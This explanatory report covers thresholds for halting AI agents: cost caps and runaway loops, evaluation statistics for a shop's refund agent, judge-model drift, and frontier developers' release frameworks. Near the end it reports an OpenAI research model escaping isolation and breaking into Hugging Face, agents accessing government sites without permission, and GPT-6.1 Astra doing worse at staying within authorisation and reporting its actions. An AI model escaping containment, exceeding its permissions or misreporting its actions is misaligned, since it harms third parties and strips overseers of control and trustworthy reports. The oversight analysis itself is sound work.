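The average call cost about $3.33, as much as eight normal refund runs. Unlike the refund agent, this agent also made over 250 calls a minute, so it was probably making many at once. A $5 cap would have allowed only one call, so a useful cap for this agent would have to be far higher. Churchill suggests a limit on the rate of calls that might have stopped the agent at call 200, after it had spent about $670.

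Churchill also argues that the agent should have stopped and asked for help as soon as it met an error it couldn't resolve. That seems like the better trigger here, because the agent also disrupted live transactions. It could write directly to the company's billing databases, and it could have done some of that damage within its first 200 calls.

An even more popular story concerns a loop that cost $47,000 over 11 days, but its versions contradict each other. *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (Carpenter, 2026) describes four agents stuck retrying. BriefGlance's *When AI Goes Rogue* describes one agent and dates the reports to early 2026. *Your Agent Loops Forever* attributes the loss to someone on Reddit. According to freeCodeCamp, nobody noticed until the invoice came, whereas TinyFish has heard that the team could see the loop but had no automatic way to stop it.

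The story seems to come from a 2025 account by the startup GetOnStack. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises that account, and *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who wrote it. In this version, two of the system's four agents kept asking each other for help and clarification.

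ZenML warns that the account also promotes GetOnStack's own product, which is meant to prevent such losses. The weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658, not $47,000. Data Party THU's repost of the account, *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, allows for further spending after week four, but according to ZenML's summary the team had stopped the loop by then. The loop may well have happened, but the $47,000 figure is unverified.

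If the weekly figures are right, this loop was also easy to catch. Spending in the second week was seven times that in the first, so anyone who compared the two at the end of the second week could have stopped the agents after about $1,000. Slow loops don't need a trigger that works in seconds, because a person can handle them if they have a reason to check the spending.

Survey data suggest that many companies couldn't stop an agent stuck in a fast loop. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. Of these, 21% relied solely on checking afterwards, such as by reading logs, and couldn't cut off spending as it happened. Another 30% used limits built into their platform, 25% had built their own gateway, and about a quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models.

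The sample is small and probably not random. Even if it were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. Plumb reports a share of 18% for companies with at least 10,000 employees and 23% for smaller ones, and rightly doesn't emphasize the difference.

The share of companies without a hard limit could also be higher than the reported figure. The four answers add up to about 100%, so respondents apparently picked one each. Some of those that picked cheaper models may also have no hard limit, since cheaper models lower the usual bill but don't limit how long a loop can run. The true share could then approach half.

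### When the expensive run is working

Any cap will sometimes stop an agent that is doing its job. Suppose a shopper returns a dozen items that came in several parcels, and the refund agent needs 45 turns. That costs $6.62, over 15 times the normal amount. The $2.10 cap in the shop's first draft would stop the run after turn 24, and the $5 cap would stop it after turn 38. Either way, the shop would pay for part of the work and get no answer.

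The shop then also has to pay a clerk, which comes to $7.50 if the clerk costs $30 an hour and this awkward case takes 15 minutes. Letting the agent finish would cost another $1.83. But the harness can't use cost alone to distinguish this run from a stuck one that would go on to spend $122.

At $5, the harness could use the progress signal to check whether the agent has established anything new in the last ten turns. If it has, the harness would extend the limit once, to $10. Otherwise, it would end the run and give the clerk the agent's notes, so the clerk doesn't have to start over. A stuck run would then cost at most $10, and would go past $5 only if the check mistook its output for progress.

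Microsoft's TokenOps intervenes before a run reaches its spending limit. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the run to a cheaper model and instructs that model to answer from the information it already has. In 27 test trials, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft compared TokenOps with having no controls, so a plain cap might have achieved much of the saving.

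Telling an agent to hurry is also riskier for refunds than for a web search. An agent that has checked eight of the twelve items might approve or refuse all twelve. Microsoft says its controls can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, and a wrong refund can easily cost more than the few dollars saved. The shop would do better to pass the case to a clerk.

Whatever the cap, the shop has to check what happens after it stops a job. Many systems automatically resubmit failed jobs. If the shop's system does this, the same broken record goes back to the agent, which spends another $4.79, and ten attempts cost about $48. The first draft therefore requires an engineer to read the log before anyone resubmits a request.

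### When nothing is stuck

Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in about four months, though no looping agent was responsible. *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (Bratton, 2026) first reported this and quoted the company's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, as saying he was "back to the drawing board". Fortune (2026) reported that the company had encouraged heavy use and ranked teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used the tools. About 95% of Uber's engineers used AI tools every month, and AI generated nearly 70% of the code they committed, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026).

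Neither a loop detector nor a sensible cap per run would have fired, because the individual runs were presumably normal. Busy coding agents spend amounts that would look alarming in almost any other workflow. In *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill*, Tokita describes a software project that ran 100 coding agents at once and used 603 billion tokens in a month across 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. The refund agent doesn't send that many in one request until turn 38, just before its cap stops it. A single threshold for both would either stop the coding agents from doing normal work or barely limit the refund agent.

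The annual budget was the right signal for Uber to watch, and it could have warned the company well in advance. Uber spent the budget in four months instead of twelve, which is three times the planned rate on average. At an even pace, it would have spent a quarter of the budget by the end of January, compared with a planned twelfth. Spending probably rose over the period, so the warning might have come in February or March instead.

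The right response for Uber would have been less obvious. Cutting off the tools would have stopped work the company had been urging employees to do. Uber eventually limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Spending on one tool doesn't count towards the limit on another, so an engineer with two tools can spend $3,000 a month. Fortune (2026) reported that by August the company had also reduced what it paid per token.

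A limit like this keeps one person's runaway agent from costing more than $1,500 a month per tool. It also stops a productive engineer who reaches it on the 20th of the month, so somebody needs the authority to approve more spending. For an annual budget, the agreed action should probably be to decide by a set date whether to raise it, with the current limits in force until then.

The refund shop can separate heavy use from waste by dividing its daily spending by the number of requests decided. If 4,000 shoppers ask for refunds after Christmas, the total doubles to $1,680 and sets off the daily alert, but each decision still costs $0.42. If the total rises but the number of requests does not, the agent is using more tokens per decision and somebody should find out why. Uber had no equivalent figure. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that it was very hard to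 connect the rising use of the tools to more useful features for customers.

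## Setting an evaluation threshold for one workflow

A refund agent that decides every request wrongly can cost the same $0.42 per run as one that decides them all correctly, so a spending trigger won't catch bad decisions. The shop's first draft therefore included a threshold of 92% on the 400 reference cases. To judge whether 92% is sensible, the shop needs to know how much the score varies by chance and how much a needless pause costs.

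### What the shop can score

The most direct signal is how often the agent agrees with human decisions. A clerk decides each request without seeing the agent's answer, and the shop counts how often the clerk's decision matches the agent's. At five minutes per request, 400 fresh cases take about 33 hours.

People also disagree. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow research integrity rules, three people labelled 1,000 responses using the same written criteria, and each pair agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of them. If the shop's clerks are no more consistent, an agent might match a single clerk only 92% of the time even if it makes no more mistakes than the clerk. The reference set partly avoids this problem because staff have agreed on its answers.

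Software can count several cheaper signals on all 2,000 daily runs:

- Valid output format: whether the result contains a decision, a real order number and an amount no higher than the price paid. Failures should be close to zero, so ten in a morning probably mean that something broke. A wrong decision in the right format still passes.
- Refusals: how often the model declines to do the task at all, as opposed to refusing a refund.
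- Escalations: how often the agent passes a request to staff. A fall can be as worrying as a rise, because the agent may have started guessing at cases it used to hand over.

Complaints come late and mostly reveal one kind of error. Shoppers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few report a refund they shouldn't have received. An agent that started approving everything would therefore get fewer complaints. Anthropic says that teams without evaluations wait for complaints and can't tell a real decline in performance from noise.

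Human review is still the most common way to check agents' outputs. In a survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents relied on people, 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules.

### An absolute threshold or a drop

An absolute threshold, such as 90%, sets the lowest accuracy the shop will accept. A threshold relative to a baseline, such as two points below the usual score, detects a drop even if accuracy is still acceptable.

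Suppose a better prompt raises the agent's accuracy to 97%, and a fault later lowers it back to 94%. The agent now makes 60 more wrong decisions a day than before the fault, but the absolute threshold doesn't trigger because the score is still above 92%.

A drop threshold, by contrast, can miss a gradual decline if the shop keeps updating the baseline. Accuracy could slip by a point a month and reach 88% after six months without falling two points below the previous month's score. The baseline should therefore stay fixed until somebody deliberately changes it. The shop can use both kinds of threshold, investigating if accuracy crosses the drop threshold and pausing the workflow if it crosses the absolute one.

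### How much the score moves by chance

Suppose first that the shop draws 400 fresh cases for every check. The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the true value by chance. For a share p of n yes-or-no results, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the refund agent, this is √(0.94 × 0.06/400) = 0.0119, or 1.19 points.

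A healthy agent scores more than two standard errors below its true accuracy about 2.3% of the time. If the shop puts its threshold there, at 91.6%, it gets about eight false alarms a year from daily checks and about 200 from hourly ones. (These figures use the normal curve. An exact calculation gives about ten a year for daily checks.)

This threshold also misses real faults. If accuracy falls to 91%, the agent makes 60 extra wrong decisions a day, but the score falls below the threshold on only about two checks in three. With daily checks, lowering the threshold to three standard errors, at 90.4%, would cut false alarms to about one every two years, but it would catch the fall to 91% on only about one check in three.

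The first draft's 92% threshold is 1.7 standard errors below normal. With a check every Monday, chance alone would trigger it about twice a year, which seems tolerable if the response takes little work.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 400 requests were 100 batches of four near-identical complaints about the same faulty shoe, they would count as only about 100 independent cases, and the standard error would double to 2.4 points. Miller found that ignoring this dependence made the standard error a third of its correct size on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

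Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If the shop's standard error were half the true one, its two-standard-error threshold would be only one true standard error below the expected score, and about one check in six would give a false alarm.

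### Faults in one kind of request

An average can hide a serious fault in a subgroup. Suppose 40 of the 400 cases involve damaged goods, and the agent's accuracy on them falls from 94% to 74%. The overall score drops by only two points, to an average of 92%, and falls below the 91.6% threshold on about two checks in five.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a similar problem, in which quality dropped on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild drop, even when a strong model scored 30% of the items. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of scoring.

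More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If the shop tracks ten groups and each has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, about a fifth of checks will produce at least one. To reduce false alarms, the shop can divide the 2.3% among the groups. For a group of 40 cases, this puts the threshold at eight wrong decisions, when two or three are normal. That threshold still detects the fall to 74% about 85% of the time.

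This doesn't work for very small groups. With five Spanish cases in the set, the agent would have to get three wrong to set off the trigger, so an agent that fails a third of all Spanish requests would usually go unnoticed. The shop has to add cases for any group it particularly cares about, even if the group then makes up a larger share of the set than of real requests.

### Running the same cases again

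The shop is unlikely to pay for 33 hours of labelling every day. It can rerun the reference set for $168 instead, but that changes the false alarm figures.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of chance variation. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the set, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. If the shop reuses the same cases, only prediction noise changes the score between runs.

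Suppose the agent always gets 340 of the cases right, always gets 12 wrong, and gets each of the other 48 right three times out of four. It averages 340 + 36 = 376 correct, or 94% as before. Only the 48 unreliable cases vary, so the standard deviation is √(48 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 3 cases, or 0.75 percentage points instead of 1.19.

With daily checks, the 91.6% threshold would now give a false alarm only about once every two years, so the shop can use a tighter one. If the alarm is set to go off at fewer than 370 correct cases, it will be false on 1.8% of checks, or about seven times a year. If 12 of the reliable cases start to fail, the score drops to 91%, and this tighter threshold detects the drop on 97% of checks.

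Comparing the results case by case is even more sensitive. Results for the 48 unreliable cases change all the time, but results for the 340 reliable ones shouldn't. Even four failures among the reliable cases would therefore be strong evidence of a change, but they could easily go unnoticed in the total.

The shop has to run the set several times beforehand to find out which cases are reliable. Ten runs cost $1,680, and two or three of the 48 unreliable cases would probably still pass all ten by luck.

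According to Wang, two models typically have to differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions, before a comparison of their separate averages is statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers from each model to each question, reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can make the remaining noise worse.

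The main drawback of a fixed set is that the score covers only those 400 cases. If the shop starts selling furniture, the score could stay at 94% while the agent gets half the furniture refunds wrong, so the shop also needs to check some live decisions.

### Checking repeatedly

A threshold with a 2.3% chance of a false alarm per check has about an even chance of giving at least one false alarm in 30 checks. Li tested the common practice of rechecking a rolling average at the 5% significance level whenever a new result arrives, and found that it gave a false alarm on 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

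A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, deals with this by adding up small shortfalls over time. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula. For a falling score, it is:

new total = max(0, old total + shortfall − k)

The shortfall is how far today's score is below the baseline, in standard deviations. The constant k is usually half the fall the shop wants to catch quickly, so k = 0.5 for a fall of one standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h, which is 5 in the textbook's example.

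Suppose yesterday's total was 1.2, and today the agent gets 370 of the 400 reference cases right, or 92.5%. That is 1.5 percentage points below normal, or two standard deviations. The new total is 1.2 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.7, so there is no alarm yet. Another two days like this would raise the total to 5.7.

The textbook compares the average number of checks before an alarm with the average for a simple threshold three standard deviations from normal. Its figures are for charts that detect both rises and falls. The left column converts them to the refund agent's score on the fixed set.

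| Real fall in the score | Simple threshold | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 checks | 465 checks | 430 checks |
| 0.75 points | 44 checks | 10 checks | 6 checks |
| 3 points | 1.2 checks | 2.0 checks | 1.2 checks |

The cumulative sum is much better at catching small lasting falls and slightly slower to catch large ones, so many factories run both. After a pause, the shop gives the total a head start by restarting it at h/2, or 2.5, instead of zero, so that an unsuccessful repair shows up sooner.

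For live decisions, the shop can use a sequential test, which updates the evidence after every case. Suppose a clerk independently decides 100 randomly chosen requests a day, which takes a little over eight hours. The shop wants to know whether the agent's error rate is still 6% or has risen to 9%.

The evidence starts at 1. Each wrong decision multiplies it by 0.09/0.06 = 1.5, because wrong decisions are 1.5 times as likely if there is a fault. Each right decision multiplies it by 0.91/0.94 = 0.968. After one wrong decision and one right one, the evidence is about 1.45. The shop acts if it ever reaches 20.

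If the agent is healthy, the average multiplier is 0.94 × 0.968 + 0.06 × 1.5 ≈ 1, so the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The shop can therefore check the evidence after every case and stop whenever it likes, and the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same kind of test for deciding, step by step, whether a single run is going wrong.

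*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the detection time by dividing the logarithm of the alarm limit by the average evidence per case. The limit here is 20, whose natural logarithm is 3.0, and each case adds 0.0070 on average if accuracy has fallen to 91%. Detection therefore takes about 430 cases, or a little over four days, during which the agent makes about 260 extra wrong decisions.

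The evidence also shrinks while the agent is working properly. After 30 good days, it is so close to zero that a new fault would take about another month to detect. The shop could start a new test regularly, but each test has its own 5% risk of a false alarm. It could also reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the test into a kind of cumulative sum chart. The 5% guarantee no longer holds with these resets, so the alarm limit has to be higher.

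### When a pause is worth it

The shop can use statistics to work out how often a threshold will misfire, but the right threshold also depends on costs. Suppose a pause costs C and would avert a loss L if there is a real fault, and let p be the probability of a fault. The expected loss from carrying on is pL, so the shop should pause when pL > C, or p > C/L.

Roulston and Smith illustrate the rule with the fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If a warning costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, C/L is $60/$600, or 10%. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though most of his warnings could then be false.

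For the refund agent, let C be $500, enough to pay clerks $30 an hour to decide 200 requests during a pause of about two and a half hours. Let L be $4,000, the cost of 200 extra wrong decisions at $20 each. The shop should pause if the probability of a real fault is above $500/$4,000, or 12.5%.

The rule requires that the pause avert the loss, so someone has to find the fault or switch to a fallback within those two and a half hours. Pausing for a whole day would cost about $5,000, more than the $4,000 it could save, so it wouldn't be worth it even if the shop were certain of a fault.

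The probability that a low score indicates a real fault depends partly on how common faults are. Suppose one daily check in 100 takes place during a real fall to 91%. Of 10,000 checks, 100 involve a fault, and the threshold of 370 correct cases catches 97 of them. The other 9,900 give about 180 false alarms. The probability of a real fault after an alarm is 97/277, or about 35%, so the shop should pause.

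If only one check in 500 involves a fault, the probability of a fault after an alarm is just under 10%, and the shop should carry on. But it can run the reference set again for another $168. If the second score is also below 370, the probability rises to about 85%. The harness should do this second run automatically and involve the refunds manager only if both scores are below 370.

People who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that fewer people respond when the threshold for a warning is lower. If the response rate equals the threshold and all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is about 58%, even if acting costs almost nothing. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. For rare events and very impatient users, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, and Roulston and Smith say the real relationship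 between threshold and response rate is poorly understood.

Large losses can be a reason to accept more false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers 30 days of warnings about an event that happens about once in 30 days and causes a loss ten times the cost of a precaution. Warning on 8% of the uneventful days gives the lowest average loss, but warning on 23% of them best limits the losses in an unusually bad month.

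The shop can probably go by the average, since it can survive a $4,000 loss. An organisation whose agent approves loans or schedules operations might reasonably pause it more often.

### Scoring by another model

On the reference set, software can compare the agent's decision with the known answer. Live requests have no known answer, so the shop may want a second model, called a judge, to assess them. If the judge reads the conversation from the last turn of a normal run, about 23,000 tokens, scoring a whole day's decisions costs about $138, while clerks would need 167 hours to score them.

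Judges do quite well in some recent tests. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and a weaker judge's did at 0.43. On the more clear-cut labels in *SciIntBench*, two judges agreed with each other 96.3% of the time.

But judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested three judges on human rights cases and found that they agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The judges may not be quite as bad as these correlations suggest, because the humans hardly agreed with each other on some of the scores, which makes their average a poor standard.

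A judge can also be worse at assessing text written by a model than text written by a person, which is a problem if it has to check an agent. In *BenGER* (2026), a German law benchmark, one judge passed a test for replacing a human reviewer when it graded solutions written by people, but failed when it graded solutions written by models. The study had few reviewers, so this result is tentative.

Refund decisions are closer to clear-cut labels than to legal essays, so a good judge will probably be useful. The shop still has to measure its errors. Let θ be the agent's true accuracy, q₁ the share of right decisions that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong decisions that it rejects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share that the judge marks as correct:

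reported accuracy = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose the judge accepts 97% of right decisions and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If true accuracy is 94%, measured accuracy is 0.94 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 92.4%. If true accuracy then falls by three points, measured accuracy falls by only 2.3 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the formula to recover the true figure:

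θ = (reported accuracy + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This gives (0.924 + 0.80 − 1)/0.77 = 94%. The correction needs good estimates of q₀ and q₁. The agent gets only 24 of the 400 reference cases wrong, so an estimate of q₀ based on those 24 has a standard error of about eight points. The shop should collect extra examples of wrong decisions.

The correction can also produce wrong results if the judge assesses one model more accurately than another. Fiedler found a case where applying the same correction to two models gave a confident but wrong answer about which was more accurate. So if the shop changes the model behind its agent, it should measure the judge's errors again on the new model's decisions.

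### When the judge itself changes

The judge usually runs on a provider's computers too, so an upstream change can affect it. Suppose the refund agent is still 94% accurate, but an updated judge now accepts only 94% of right decisions instead of 97%. The reported accuracy falls from 92.4% to 89.6%. The shop adjusts this figure using the judge's old error rates, gets 90.3%, and may pause an agent whose accuracy hasn't changed.

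A more lenient judge is worse. Suppose the agent's true accuracy falls to 91%, while the judge starts to accept 99% of correct decisions and reject only 70% of wrong ones. The reported accuracy is then 92.8%, slightly higher than before, so no alarm goes off even though the agent makes 60 extra wrong decisions a day.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by having three pairs of old and new models score the same research proposals. One new judge was clearly more lenient, and another was possibly stricter. The third, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each, so someone who read only the explanations might have noticed nothing wrong.

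If all the judge's scores have moved by a similar amount, the shop can recalibrate them. If the judge now ranks cases differently, the shop has to rescore the old cases. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for that job, but it may still work for others. Mistral-Small 3.2, for example, could still tell good code from bad. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on known cases before relying on it, which takes about 200 calls.

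That test works for planned replacements. To catch a silent change, Li has the judge keep rescoring a fixed set of cases with human labels, called anchors. A decline in the refund agent can't affect its old decisions, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge must have changed. (Whether the agent's own model has changed is a separate question.)

Li replayed data from two public datasets and replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the first dataset and in 50 of 60 on the second. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

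Having too few anchors can also lead the shop to blame the wrong system. In one of Li's simulations, the judge became harsher and the product stayed the same, but the method identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs because the product's alarm went off first. Li reduces this risk by waiting for another 300 items before blaming the product. For the refund shop, 300 items is less than four hours of requests, so waiting would usually be worthwhile.

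The shop's anchors should include many wrong decisions. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 12, far too few to show that the judge had started accepting more mistakes. A set of 100 right and 100 wrong decisions would be much better.

Anchors can't detect every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can become less reliable when the cases change, for example because the company has a new policy. The shop's judge might assess shoe refunds well and furniture refunds badly, and anchors about shoes wouldn't reveal this. All the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* that used judges kept some human review. They sent cases to experts when the judge was unsure, and some also checked a random sample of the cases where it was confident.

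## Thresholds that hold back a model at its developer

The companies that develop large models also set thresholds on evaluation results and use them to decide whether to release a model. Some of these thresholds are minimums, like the shop's, so a model that scores too low on a test of honesty is not released. Others are maximums, used for tests of dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers.

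That makes testing mistakes that lower the score dangerous. If the shop tests its refund agent carelessly, perhaps with a broken order lookup, the score falls and somebody investigates. But if a developer tests a model's hacking ability carelessly, the lower score makes the model look safe.

### If-then commitments

Rules of this kind are called if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer must hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must ensure that users can't easily get that help.

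Threshold commitments appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become. Someone who doubts that a model will ever reach the threshold can still agree to the commitment, because they expect it to be a very small burden.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, set out the general form of a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own the same month. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

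### What the frameworks require now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. The policy still has capability thresholds, and the one for AI research is met if AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means progress in what AI can do, not researchers' productivity. The two can differ because researchers could work twice as fast and still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

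The April update also states that Anthropic remains free to pause development when the policy doesn't require it. This is much weaker than a commitment to pause, since nobody can identify when Anthropic should have paused.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in under five months.

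OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

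OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. The April 2025 version of the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was rewriting them.

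The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds an early warning. The company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm, and sets a lower alert threshold on its tests. The gap should be wide enough that a model below the alert threshold can't reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, the company prepares a response, and internal governance bodies review the safety argument before release. Google, like the other two developers, can revise its framework.

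GovAI notes that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws make it harder for a company to drop its framework quietly, but the company still writes most of the thresholds.

### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI withheld

In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had reached its Critical cyber threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It started taking these steps before it confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days after the statement.

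Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra discovered and used two previously unknown ones. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and, in a separate attack, took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

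OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks. In July, an internal research model had escaped its isolation during a cyber test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, at about the same time, Anthropic was insisting its own measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

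OpenAI concluded that its safeguards for Astra were sufficient for release, but they can affect ordinary customers. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stops activity that it classifies as unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review the action, but a task sent through the programming interface stops without one. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work that seems unrelated to security. If the shop ran its refund agent on such a model, it would need staff to pick up the stopped requests, just as it does when its own spending cap ends a run.

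OpenAI had planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

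The problem this time was alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Customers pay for persistence, but it also leads agents to look for ways around restrictions.

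OpenAI withheld the model the day before its annual developer conference, which left it with one fewer model to sell to developers and suggests that the threshold had some force. But restraint also had some publicity value, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the day the conference began, and OpenAI had just paused training after its agents accessed government websites without permission. The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

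In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company with sole authority to withhold a model can also release one without outside approval. Still, an outside body would need access to the model and the staff to test it, and would face its own pressures.

A release decision also comes late, since a model can do harm inside the company first. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the new process. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to use by the public, with a safety review before each move. The review before staff use is very important because the model then gains access to the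 internet, the company's messages and its source code.

### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, using a survey of its own staff as part of the evidence. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

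METR's (2026) review found that the risk report Anthropic published that month did not adequately support its conclusion on AI research. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to its questions' framing and lack of detail. Earlier METR research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. In a November review, METR said that Anthropic's next report, from August, understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work.

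METR also made its own estimate from Anthropic's internal data, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold.

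METR's "twice as fast" and the doubling that the policy describes measure different things. The policy compares progress with 2018–2024, while METR's baseline is a later period. If progress was already faster in that later period than it had been before, twice that pace would be well above the threshold. But METR looked at well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work.

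The threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected, and Anthropic did not rely on a measured doubling. It said in the filing that the decision came from "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, and stated explicitly that it was not a conclusion about current models.

Acting on an expectation makes sense when safeguards take a long time to build. A company that waits until progress has measurably doubled may need months to improve its security, while the models keep improving. Both this approach and OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording put the burden on whoever wants to show that the model is safe.

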